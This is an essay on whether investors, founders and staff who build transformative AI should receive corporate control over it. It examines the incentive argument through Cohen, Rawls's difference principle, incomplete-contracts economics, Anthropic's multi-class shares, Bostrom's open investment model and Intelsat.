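# Should the builders of transformative AI be rewarded with control over it? The incentive argument and its critics

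## The argument and its terms

Defenders of the incentive argument for control claim that investors and developers will not fund or build transformative AI unless they expect to control it. They add that everyone else should accept that control because everyone gains from the AI. Their reasoning adapts an older defence of economic inequality that is familiar from debates over taxes on high earners and that philosophers have debated for half a century.

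In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "transformative AI" to mean roughly an artificial general intelligence capable enough to profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security. "Control" here means people's power to decide what such a system does and whom it serves, not technical methods for restraining an AI that misbehaves.

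Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Transformative AI would make everyone better off, including the people who are worst off.
2. Its builders will not build it, or will build it less well, unless they get control over it.
3. An inequality is just when it benefits the worst off.
4. So the builders should have control over it.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims. Step 3 is a moral claim that comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it the difference principle. Step 4 follows only if power over an AI is the kind of inequality that Rawls's principle covers, which is open to dispute.

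These steps are modeled on an argument about income tax. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, then Britain's chancellor, cut the top rate from 60 to 40 percent. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) set out the case for keeping the cut as a syllogism. The moral premise was that inequalities are justifiable when they make the worst off materially better off. The factual premise was that talented people produce more at the lower rate and that the worst off gain as a result. Cohen did not contest the factual premise. His objection, which he developed through what he called the interpersonal test, concerned what happens when the talented rich themselves make the argument to others.

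Step 1 changes when the argument is about AI rather than income. A surgeon's operation is much the same whatever the surgeon earns, so the size of the reward can be settled separately from the value of the work. But whoever controls an AI decides what it does, and therefore who benefits, so step 1 has to mean that transformative AI *under its builders' control* would leave everyone better off. It also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If a public body would have built a similar system a year later, the builders' control gives the worst off one year of earlier benefits, minus whatever they would have gained from public ownership.

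There is still a case for optimism about step 1. Bostrom imagines an AI boom so large that one person owns 1,000 galaxies. If that person gave away just 0.1 percent, every human being alive could have ten solar systems. Taxing AI profits and spending the money on foreign aid might have a similar effect. But Bostrom warns that the boom may not be this large, that the generosity of people and states may change after such an upheaval, and that many people want to rank above others, a wish abundance cannot satisfy for everyone. The same paper lists catastrophe from misaligned or misused AI among the risks. So it seems fair to treat step 1 as a claim about what happens if things go well.

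### What a builder might receive

"Give the builders control" could refer to more than one reward, and money is a further reward that people often run together with it. Three terms keep them apart:

- Profit rights are a claim to a share of the money an AI company earns.
- Corporate control is the power to elect directors and decide what the company does.
- Control over the AI's aims is the power to decide what values the AI acts on, whom it serves and how people may use it.

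Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how far the law lets a company separate profit rights from corporate control. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, using multi-class shares, which can carry different numbers of votes, or none. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the sale, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

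| Class | Main holders | Profit rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes, equal to Class A | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
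| E | Staff other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought about $26.0 billion of the non-voting Class N shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that they paid $83.00 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A. These companies acquired rights to profits but no corporate control. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, choose most of the directors, and Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested.

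The co-founders hold the two kinds of reward through different shares. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, while their majority vote comes from the single Class F share, which pays nothing. Lichtenberg points out that a co-founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote.

No class of share directly confers control over the AI's aims. In practice, that control tends to follow corporate control, since the people who run an AI company choose, in Bostrom's description, which products to develop, whom to sell them to and with what limits on their use. But the two can be separated, as in Bostrom's example of the American defence industry. The US government typically owns no stake in Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, yet it exerts a great deal of control over both as their main customer,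 through rules on sharing technology with foreigners, through officials it places at contractors' plants, and through its legal power to put its own orders first. The shareholders elect the directors and collect the profits, while the government has much of the say over what the firms make and for whom. A government could treat an AI company in the same way.

Step 2 is a different claim for each kind of reward. Evidence that builders need a large financial return is not evidence that they need votes. A founder might need votes to guard against dismissal without needing the final say over an AI's values. The conclusion in step 4 can therefore cover only the rewards for which step 2 is true.

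### Who the builders are

"They would not do it otherwise" may be true of some builders and false of others. Investors supply money, founders start the company and usually lead it, and staff do most of the research and engineering. A person can belong to more than one of these groups, as the Anthropic co-founders do, but the groups may have different reasons for taking part. Cohen examined rewards for skill and talent, and set aside the separate incentive argument for high returns on capital. His criticism therefore applies directly to founders and staff, but extending it to investors would take further argument.

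Elon Musk has given the bluntest public version of step 2 among founders. In a January 2024 post, reproduced in Axios' *Elon Musk threatens to pursue AI on his own* (2024), Musk, who then held 13 percent of the carmaker Tesla, asked for about 25 percent of the votes. He said he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics with less, and without it "would prefer to build products outside of Tesla". He was still worried about control in July 2025, when he told an earnings call that he did not want activist shareholders to be able to oust him easily (Fortune, 2025).

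Musk's demand is weaker than step 2 in one important respect, because he threatened to build the products somewhere else, not to leave them unbuilt. If he had left, Tesla's shareholders would have lost something, but the worst off might have received much the same AI from another company. The incentive argument works only if a builder's refusal affects whether transformative AI gets built, when it arrives, or how good it is. With several well-funded companies pursuing the same goal, one founder's refusal may make little difference, though a refusal by every capable founder would make a great deal.

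Founders also differ in how much control they ask for and when. Musk wanted enough votes to have influence, but not so many that other shareholders couldn't overrule him. The Anthropic co-founders took a majority of votes on most shareholder matters, although the trust still elects most of the board. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders were to hold extra voting power for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. They had already built several generations of Claude by then. This could mean that they never needed the extra votes, or that they needed them only once they faced the prospect of public shareholders.

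The incentive argument applies less clearly to staff. One engineer among many cannot expect to control the company personally, so control can hardly be a reward for that engineer as salary is. But staff may care who does control the company, and may be willing to work for some leaders and not others. They can also have influence as a group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

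Bostrom mentions all three groups when he suggests that his own proposal, which keeps AI development in companies open to investors worldwide, may be more agreeable to current "leadership, personnel, and investors" than a government-run project. He also doubts that an idealised United Nations project would suit existing power-holders and potential funders, and therefore that anyone would set one up. These judgements concern which arrangements might be adopted, and leave open whether each group requires control or would settle for money and a tolerable employer. If only the founders insist on votes, the incentive argument supports votes for the founders but gives no reason to give investors any.

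### Incentive, desert and entitlement

People who want builders to have control often also think that the builders have earned it, or that the AI belongs to them because they made it. Cohen separated such claims from the incentive argument at the start of his lectures. He noted that people on the political right say the rich are entitled to their wealth because they produced part of it, which would not otherwise have existed, and got the rest through gifts or voluntary trade with others who had a right to what they gave. Some who make this claim also think producers are entitled to what they produce *because* they morally deserve it, while others make no appeal to desert. Cohen distinguished both views from the utilitarian defence, that inequality enlarges the economy and with it total human happiness. In the incentive argument he went on to examine, what counts is the position of the badly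 off, whatever happens to the total.

Claims of desert and entitlement rest on what someone has already done, while the incentive argument depends on what someone will do if offered a reward. Suppose a founder would have built a transformative AI for an ordinary salary. A believer in entitlement can still hold that the system belongs to the founder, but the incentive argument gives the founder no claim to control it, because the reward would not have changed what the founder did. A founder who has no special merit, but who is indispensable and will not do the work without being given control, has a weak claim of desert and a strong incentive case.

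Once the AI exists, nobody needs an incentive to build it, so the forward-looking argument also changes. Someone who still wants the builders to have control on incentive grounds must argue that society promised it to them, or that breaking faith with them now would discourage the builders of the next system. The entitlement argument avoids this problem because it is about what builders are owed for something they have already made.

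Cohen called the incentive argument "naked" when it is made without appeal to desert or entitlement. He observed that advocates of the naked argument often present this as an advantage, because they can address people who reject controversial ideas about who deserves what. Rawls's defence of incentives takes this form. Cohen said his own criticism lapses when someone combines the incentive argument with claims of desert or entitlement. He did not accept the combined argument, but he did not claim to have refuted it.

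An AI builder may answer Cohen by also claiming to own the technology. The builder can then no longer rely only on the benefit to the worst off, and has to defend a theory of ownership broad enough to cover power over a technology that could reshape everyone's life.

### What remains to settle

Without those additions, the incentive argument leaves four questions. Do builders need control, or would profit rights be enough? Which builders need it, given that investors, founders and staff may want different things? How much do they need, from Musk's quarter of the votes, through a permanent majority, to the power to set an AI's values? If some builders would refuse to work without control, would their refusal make it just for them to have it? Evidence about share sales, experiments and the conduct of AI companies bears on the first three questions. The fourth is a moral question, and it would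 remain even if every investor, founder and engineer sincerely refused to take part without control.

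## The economic case that builders need control as well as profit

Economists who study contracts have a good reason to think that an investor who is due a tenth of an AI company's profits may also need a vote. The people who run the company make many decisions that affect its profits, and no contract can settle all of those decisions in advance. This research gives builders their best case for step 2 of the incentive argument, the *necessity premise*, which is the claim that they would not build transformative AI, or would build it less well, without the reward in question.

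### Decisions that contracts leave open

Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then wants more because the book sells well. If their contract doesn't cover a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart (1986) used this example in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* to explain what ownership is. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it, meaning every right that a contract does not give to someone else.

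The publisher and printer will probably agree on a second run, since both can gain from it. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so can demand a larger share of the gain. The lasting harm is that someone who expects a partner to take much of the return later will invest less at the start.

Economists call this squeeze "hold-up". In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) described a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the plant turns out to need low-ash coal, which nobody had thought to specify. The mine can keep delivering high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, or charge a high price for switching. A plant owner who expects this may instead build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport every year. Buying the mine in advance removes the threat, because the plant's owner can then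 order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses to dig it.

Buying the mine also gives its manager less reason to look for better methods. The manager, now an employee, needs permission to try one and may have to give up much of the gain from it. The new owner cannot make an enforceable promise to interfere only when it helps, because residual rights are powers that nobody could list in advance. Grossman and Hart concluded that one firm should buy another only when the control it gains makes its own managers more productive by a greater amount than the loss of control makes the other firm's managers less productive.

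People with valuable ideas don't always need to own what they work on to have an incentive to develop those ideas. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240, but only to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and bargain with the tycoon alone, which gives the chef 120 and makes learning worthwhile. The chef would also get 120 by owning the yacht, so the chef's ownership gives no more incentive than the tycoon's.

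Suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on a skill that adds another 240. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper faces a three-way split and won't invest. If the tycoon owns it, both the chef and the skipper will invest. The tycoon is therefore the best owner, despite investing nothing, because neither skill has value without the tycoon as a customer. By the same reasoning, a government that was the only possible buyer of some AI system might be its best owner, even if private engineers had all the ideas.

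### Votes as protection for investors

Hart applied the argument to finance, with an investor in the place of the power plant. A company's manager might take a huge salary, reinvest profits that the investor wanted as dividends, or stay on as chief executive when someone else would do better. A contract cannot rule out every such move, but an investor with enough votes can stop many of them.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 300 or nothing. Its average return is 150, so it is worth doing. An investor will put up the 100 only if the expected payment is at least 100, the amount the investor could keep by staying out. Economists call this the participation constraint. Since the project succeeds only half the time, the investor needs at least 200 of the 300 when it does. Whether the founders can credibly promise that much depends on how much of the return insiders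 can divert to themselves.

| Share insiders can divert | Most the investor can receive on success | Expected value to the investor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 150 | 75 | Nobody invests |
| One third | 200 | 100 | The investor just breaks even |
| One fifth | 240 | 120 | The project goes ahead |

If votes for the investor cut diversion from a half to a fifth, a project that nobody would otherwise fund gets funded. The founders gain as well. If competing investors settle for 200, the founders keep the remaining 100, including the 60 they divert. Their average gain is 50, which is the project's entire surplus. Without the votes they would get nothing. Profit rights alone can therefore be too little to get a project funded, even when everyone agrees that it is a good one.

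In this example, though, the investor needs a power to stop diversion. Strict auditing, court-enforced limits on pay, or a veto over deals between the company and its managers would work as well as votes if it kept diversion below a third. The investor does not need to choose what an AI values or whom it serves. Someone else could make those choices, provided they left enough of the 300 intact. If a regulator banned the most lucrative uses and cut the return to 180, the investor could expect at most 90, even if insiders diverted nothing, and would not invest. Investors therefore have a reason to want predictable rules about how people may use an AI, which is much less than control over the AI's aims.

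The example also gives investors the votes to protect them from founders. This is a reason not to let founders hold a permanent majority, unless something else restrains them. The claim that builders need control cannot mean that investors and founders both need the final say over the same company.

Voting rights give investors little power over people who can't be replaced. Hart described an earlier model of his and John Moore's in which a project costs 100 and will yield 120. Halfway through, the manager threatens to leave. If the project is worthless without her and the two sides bargain as equals, the investor gets only 60, and an investor who foresees this won't lend. Being able to dismiss the manager doesn't help, because she is already threatening to leave. Assets that keep their value without her, such as buildings and machines, give the investor some protection. By this reasoning,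 an AI company whose value lay mostly in a few researchers would be hard to fund, however many votes it offered investors.

Economists also dispute the theory's foundations. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that people could, in principle, write a contract that makes each side report its costs truthfully, by letting the other side challenge the report and fining whoever turns out to be wrong. Such contracts would serve the purpose Hart had given to ownership. Hart replied that he knew of no real contract like this and concluded that people are not rational enough to write them. The claim that investors need votes therefore rests partly on how people do business, and a better way of writing or enforcing contracts would weaken it.

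### When the founder should keep control

Founders' own argument for control comes from a model that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1992. In the model, an entrepreneur with an idea but no money seeks funding from an investor who cares only about the financial return. The entrepreneur also cares about what economists call private benefits, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision or being in charge.

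A founder with full control may pursue the vision at the expense of profit, so the investor may refuse to fund the company. But if the investor has full control, they may destroy something that matters more to the founder than the extra profit matters to the investor. The founder would pay to prevent this but doesn't have the money. Under some assumptions, the best contract lets control pass between them, so that the founder has control when the private benefits are large relative to profits and the investor has it when profits matter more. In practice, the investor often takes over in bad times, when a founder might keep a failing company alive just to stay in the job. Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) points out that ordinary debt has a similar effect, since shareholders decide while a company is solvent and creditors gain power if it defaults.

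Real contracts fit this pattern fairly well. Hart cited a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital deals in software, information technology and telecommunications. These deals often gave the venture capitalist control of the board or a majority of votes if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. When a company did very well, the venture capitalist gave up most control rights.

In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) recalled that he and Aghion first built the model around founders who were more optimistic than their investors about risky projects, and switched to private benefits after other theorists almost unanimously told them to. In the original version, the founder most wants control where the two sides disagree most, and that disagreement is likely to grow as the company's prospects improve. This seems to fit an AI founder who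 expects to build transformative AI while the investors expect to sell office software.

Transformative AI would be the greatest success an AI company could have, so contracts of this kind would leave founders in charge of the company just when its decisions matter most to everyone else. That may well be the best deal for the founder and the investor, but the model includes only their gains. In the model, a founder's wish to make AI safe and a wish to be famous are both private benefits that the investor does not share. Bolton himself called the notion of private benefits somewhat vague. The model therefore supports giving founders some control, but it cannot show that the public would gain from it.

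When economists do count harm to other people, the same theory can favour public control. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied it to prisons. A government's contract with a private prison company can cover food, health care and education, but it leaves large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. The company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, which a public owner could forbid. But a private warden has more reason to look for better methods. The three economists concluded that private provision makes sense for rubbish collection, that the case for it is weak in maximum-security prisons, and that it makes no sense for the army, the police or foreign policy.

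An AI company needs new ideas, which favours private control, but its decisions could harm outsiders in ways no contract foresees, which favours public control. The theory does not determine how much weight each consideration deserves. But an AI that could do much of the work of armies and police forces looks more like the cases in which Hart and his colleagues rejected private provision.

### The fear of expropriation

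AI companies also face a possible hold-up by governments, which can change the terms after a company has spent billions and succeeded. Bostrom thinks investors may reasonably fear this. American defence contractors have protected themselves fairly successfully by lobbying heavily, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. AI companies may find this harder because they will probably employ few people for their size, the public may blame them for mass unemployment, and enormous profits would make them a tempting target.

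Votes are a poor defence against expropriation, because even shareholders who hold every vote in a company cannot overrule a legislature. Most of Bostrom's remedies would work whoever held the votes. They include public pledges, treaties, data centres in several countries, and wide share ownership among political and economic elites, who would then lose money from a seizure. His most drastic suggestion is a remote kill switch. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signals. This would let foreign governments, but not the company's founders, collectively veto expropriation.

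Strong protection for investors may also undercut step 1, the claim that everyone gains. Bostrom proposes that the host government promise not to nationalise an AI company or impose special punitive taxes on it. Ordinary taxes would continue, and he counts on them to spread the benefits. But if the profits were far larger than anyone planned for, that promise could rule out one of the more obvious ways of sharing them with the worst off.

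### If money loses its importance

OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be hard to know what role money will play after artificial general intelligence, and advised them to think of their investment as something like a donation. This suggests an argument for control that doesn't apply to a coal mine. If dividends may one day buy nothing that matters, a builder might want a say over the AI instead.

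The argument depends on why money would become less important. Perhaps goods will become so abundant, as in the boom Bostrom imagines, that extra wealth makes little difference. A larger share of profits would then be a weak incentive, but even a tiny share would be an ample reward, and builders could enjoy it without voting rights. Control would still appeal to people who want status or care how the future goes, and those motives may be strong, but they are different from the fear of not being paid.

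More worryingly, whoever controls the AI could ignore everyone else's property rights. Shares would then have value only to the extent that their holders could enforce them.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give some reason to expect that claims on capital will matter more after AGI than they do now. They note that the share of income going to the owners of capital may rise greatly as AI takes over people's jobs. People with little in savings might have no way to earn a living, while a stake in an AI company could be worth a great deal. But they distinguish the income that capital produces from control of the capital itself, and compare plans for redistribution by how much control each would give citizens. A universal basic income provides cash and very little control. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state act as a shareholder for its citizens. Under "universal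 basic capital", people own shares themselves, with or without votes. Trammell and Ho explain that control might matter because a basic income relies on the state continuing to pay people whose labour it no longer needs.

This is the investor's worry about non-voting shares, applied to everyone, and it is a problem for the incentive argument. Under step 1, the worst off would receive most of their gains as income, cheap services or gifts, without any control. If income without control is too insecure for a large investor, it is surely too insecure for a household with no savings, and step 1 is in doubt. If it is secure enough for the household, investors can rely on it too, and this reason for believing step 2 fails. A defender could reply that only the investor has to put up money, so only the investor's fears affect whether the AI gets built. This is a fair defence of step 2, but it doesn't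 make step 1 any more believable.

Trammell and Ho think the pessimism may be excessive. Nearly every developed country makes large and lasting transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and these transfers do not have to end.

Investors do not behave as if profit rights were about to become worthless. The technology companies that bought Anthropic's Class N shares paid billions for profit rights alone, without insisting on votes as insurance against a world in which money has stopped mattering. The purchase is weak evidence about what money will be worth after transformative AI, because the companies may expect to earn their return before it arrives, or may think it unlikely to arrive at all. It is better evidence about step 2, which concerns what investors insist on before they pay.

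### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom's "open global investment" model for governing AI is meant to give builders and other powerful people enough to secure their support. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would set rules for safety and use. He considers the present situation a rough approximation of the model, so the main practical lesson may be to resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation.

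In Bostrom's example of a single American company, three classes of share all receive profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world might buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company could give 1,000-vote shares to its founders and other key parties. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread. Still, with these numbers, a shareholder's portion of the votes could be far larger than their portion of the profits. If the founders' 1,000-vote shares made up 1 percent of all shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes.

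One of Bostrom's main arguments is that his model would distribute both financial gains and influence more equally than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, against 0.96 for a project in which all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. But the first estimate measures who owns stock. It applies to influence only if votes roughly follow shares, which they would not do if founders held shares with 1,000 votes each.

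Apart from rewarding founders, founder shares can protect a company's mission. Bostrom imagines a company that gives up billions in profit because it sees a 40 percent chance that its AI models are conscious or otherwise deserve moral concern. Ordinary shareholders might rebel, and extra votes would let the founders keep to the original mission. But the same votes would also protect founders who abandoned it. Bostrom also hopes that charities and other independent organisations with a duty to benefit humanity will own a significant part of the company, which might protect the mission without relying so heavily on the character of a few people.

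Bostrom's case for the model relies on what he calls incentive compatibility, which means that the people who could wreck an arrangement must find it attractive enough to adopt and to keep supporting. He doubts that a United Nations project would suit "current power-holders and potential funders", but this is a weaker claim than the necessity premise. People who would block a UN project might still build AI under some other arrangement that gave them less than they have now. Bostrom adds that no international organisation runs a frontier AGI project and that, as far as the public knows, no national government does either. That is a reason not to rely on such a project soon, but it does not prove that one would fail.

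He offers his model as a second-best option, which he considers prudent to develop in case the best one proves unattainable. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink governance from the beginning. So even if his argument succeeds, it supports company control only as a stopgap and doesn't entitle a builder to permanent control over an AI's aims.

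### Intelsat and votes for states

Governments have shared control of a valuable new technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite communications system. Member states put in capital and earned a return on it, but their votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the vote. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

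The history bears on steps 1 and 2. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite network, and letting it do so would probably have been the fastest way to get an international service. But most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The American government wanted a system that reached them, largely to win influence during the Cold War. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969. Who controlled the technology affected who benefited from it, and AT&T's network might have come sooner but done less for the worst off.

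Political control did not deter private investors either. Comsat, the company that Congress created to represent the United States and that managed the satellite system at first, raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the government successfully pushed for the type of satellite it preferred. The parallel with AI is loose, because the government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every American launcher, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the chips.

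MacAskill later turned this history into a tentative plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where votes would depend on equity instead of use. The United States would hold 52 percent, eight other founding countries would hold 15 percent between them, and all countries that keep to the rules would share another 10 percent. Further countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries could vote, so private investors would have profit rights without corporate control. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone, but decisions about the AI's basic values, its deployment and the release of the trained model would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

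In MacAskill's plan, the project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Bostrom expects AI companies to find such contract work less attractive than running their own projects. He is probably right, but they may still accept it. The participation constraint requires only that the offer beat their alternatives, and the plan's member countries would ban all frontier training outside the project.

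## What Rawls allows, and whether it reaches control

Suppose some builders would refuse to build transformative AI unless they controlled it. Whether everyone else should accept those terms depends on step 3 of the incentive argument, the principle that an inequality is just when it benefits the worst off. Rawls defended a principle of this kind, but he ranked it below two others, and a builder who appeals to it has to satisfy those as well.

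### The principles and their order

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or luck. He argued that they would choose these, in order of priority:

1. Equal liberty: everyone has the same basic liberties, as extensive as they can be while everyone has them.
2. Fair equality of opportunity: desirable positions are open to all, and people with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects of reaching them, whatever class they were born into.
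3. The difference principle: social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Rawls's first principle is equal liberty, and his second combines fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle. The basic liberties include voting, holding public office, free speech, liberty of conscience, personal property, and freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest. He left out unlimited freedom of contract and the right to own means of production, so under his theory a builder can't claim ownership of an AI system as a basic liberty.

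The order of priority rules out some bargains that would make everyone richer. Rawls imagined people willing to give up certain political rights for a large economic return, and said his principles forbid this exchange. He also described a looser rule, the "general conception" of justice, which would permit any inequality that left everyone better off, including inequality of liberty. Someone who offers people wealth in return for political power over them is relying on the looser rule.

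Rawls allows exceptions. A society may limit a liberty to protect its whole system of liberties, and it may give some people less liberty than others if the arrangement is acceptable to those who have less. *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* notes that the ban on trading liberty for wealth also holds only under "reasonably favorable conditions". Rawls meant conditions in which a society could run effective democratic institutions if it had the political will. The United States plainly could, so an American AI company would struggle to argue that the country is too poor or disorganised for equal liberty.

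Rawls was also less sure of the difference principle than of the principles that rank above it, including equal liberty. In the preface to the revised edition, he wrote that the case for it is less evident and unlikely ever to be as strong. A builder who uses the difference principle to override equal liberty is therefore relying on the principle that Rawls thought had the weaker case.

### Why entrepreneurs may earn more

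Rawls's defence of incentives takes up about a paragraph. People born into the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than people born into the class of unskilled labourers. Rawls argued that this gap is permissible only if narrowing it would leave the labourers even worse off. He suggested that the hope of greater rewards might encourage entrepreneurs to innovate and make the economy more efficient, which would raise labourers' prospects too, but he said he would not consider how far this is true. The passage therefore describes what a defender of high rewards would have to prove, but gives no evidence for it.

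A small example shows how much inequality the difference principle permits. The figures are lifetime incomes in arbitrary units.

| Arrangement | Each builder | Each of the worst off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same income, and nobody builds the AI | 10 | 10 |
| Builders get a moderate share of the profits | 40 | 25 |
| Builders get a very large share of the profits | 90 | 20 |

Under the difference principle, society should choose the moderate share, because it gives the worst off the most, 25 units. The worst off gain 15 units as the builders' income rises by the first 30, then lose 5 as it rises by another 50. Rawls called the expectations of the better off "excessive" when reducing them would help the worst off, and he considered such an arrangement unjust.

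The very large share still leaves everyone better off than equality does, with the worst off having 20 instead of 10. That satisfies step 3 as people usually put it. It doesn't satisfy Rawls's own principle, which compares an arrangement with every feasible alternative, because the moderate share is better for the worst off. So builders must show both that everyone gains from an AI under their control and that no arrangement with less control would do more for the worst off.

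The builders might reply that they would refuse to work for 40. If so, the moderate share is unavailable, and the worst off can get at most 20. But it is unavailable only because the builders refuse it. Cohen's critique depends on whether a reward is "necessary" in the strict sense that people could not do the work without it, or only in the lax sense that they would choose not to.

Rawls thought that, other things equal, giving the better off too much is a worse fault than giving them too little, which might suggest caution about any reward whose necessity is in doubt. His ranking is a poor guide near the point where investors would refuse to invest, because other things are not equal there. Transformative AI may need all-or-nothing investments. In the example, the worst off fall from 25 to 10 if society offers slightly less than investors require, but lose only 5 if it overpays.

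The difference principle also sets no limit on how much the best off can gain. If a further arrangement gave each builder a million units and each of the worst off 26, the principle taken alone would favour it. Rawls relied on his other principles, equal liberty and fair opportunity, to prevent fortunes that would let their owners dominate everyone else, and those principles matter even more when the reward is power.

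### From income to authority

Rawls's text gives builders some support for extending his argument from money to control. He applied his second principle to income and wealth and to "organizations that make use of differences in authority and responsibility". He also listed the prerogatives of authority, along with income and wealth, as goods that people may hold unequally. A surgeon may direct nurses, and a manager may direct engineers, if the arrangement benefits the worst off and the positions are open to all. A builder can argue that running an AI company is another such position.

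Even then, income figures like those in the table would not be enough to judge the arrangement. Rawls measured people's prospects by "primary goods", the things people need whatever their plans in life, and these include authority as well as money. He mostly used income as a measure of both because he assumed that people with more authority tend to be better off in other ways too.

That assumption fits AI companies badly. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors have no profit rights, and the share that carries the co-founders' majority vote pays nothing. An AI boom could also make the worst off rich while leaving them no say over the technology. Rawls weighed one good against another by asking which combination a representative member of the worst-off group would rationally prefer. Someone short of food would probably take the income, but a person who already has 25 units might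 well refuse to give up all influence over the future for a 26th.

Fair equality of opportunity is a further obstacle, though a fairly mild one for an ordinary founder, since other people can start rival companies. But if the first company to build transformative AI gained a lasting lead, and its founders held control permanently, equally talented people would never have a chance at the same position. Making those people richer would not justify excluding them, because fair opportunity ranks above the difference principle. Rawls held that an inequality of opportunity must increase the opportunities of those who have fewer. Founders' votes would be much easier to defend on these terms if they expired after a few years.

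### Political liberty and its fair value

Rawls thought the right to vote was not enough by itself, so a builder can't meet his standard just by pointing out that nobody loses that right when a company builds a powerful AI. He required that the political liberties have their "fair value", meaning that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics and winning office, regardless of wealth. He didn't demand this for every liberty. Religious freedom need not be worth the same to someone who wants to build a cathedral as to someone who prays at home. He treated the political liberties differently because the political forum has limited space, and the rich can crowd others out of it.

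Economic advantage tends to grow once it brings political influence. Those with more money steer public debate, legislation comes to favour them, and they can then use the power of the state to protect their position. Rawls thought universal suffrage was too weak to counter this where private contributions pay for parties and elections. He proposed public funding for political parties, along with taxes on inheritance and gifts to break up concentrations of wealth before they turned into political power.

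By this standard, even profit rights without votes could be a problem. The fortunes that Anthropic's co-founders hold in Class A shares, for instance, could buy political influence even if the shares carried no votes. The remedy would be taxes and limits on political spending, which a company could accept without changing who runs it.

Control over a widely used AI is a more direct route to influence. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI companies can affect elections without proper accountability, and that this subjects people to domination, meaning arbitrary and unaccountable power, even if the companies don't deliberately interfere. A Rawlsian objection requires less than this, because fair value is in danger if the people who decide how an AI discusses politics have a much better chance than other citizens of shaping what voters believe.

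Builders could still try to justify unequal political power on grounds that Rawls would recognise. John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century that educated people should have extra votes, because he thought everyone would gain from their better judgement. Rawls used the proposal to show what such a justification would require, without endorsing or rejecting it. He compared the state to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because the captain knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. If government were like this, he conceded, extra votes might be perfectly just.

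A safety-minded AI company could similarly argue that its staff understand the dangers better than most voters do, and that if they don't control the first transformative AI, a reckless competitor or a dictator might. This is a better argument than the offer of wealth, because it appeals to the security of everyone's other liberties. It might justify giving experts a good deal of authority over safety.

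I doubt that it would justify giving them the final say.

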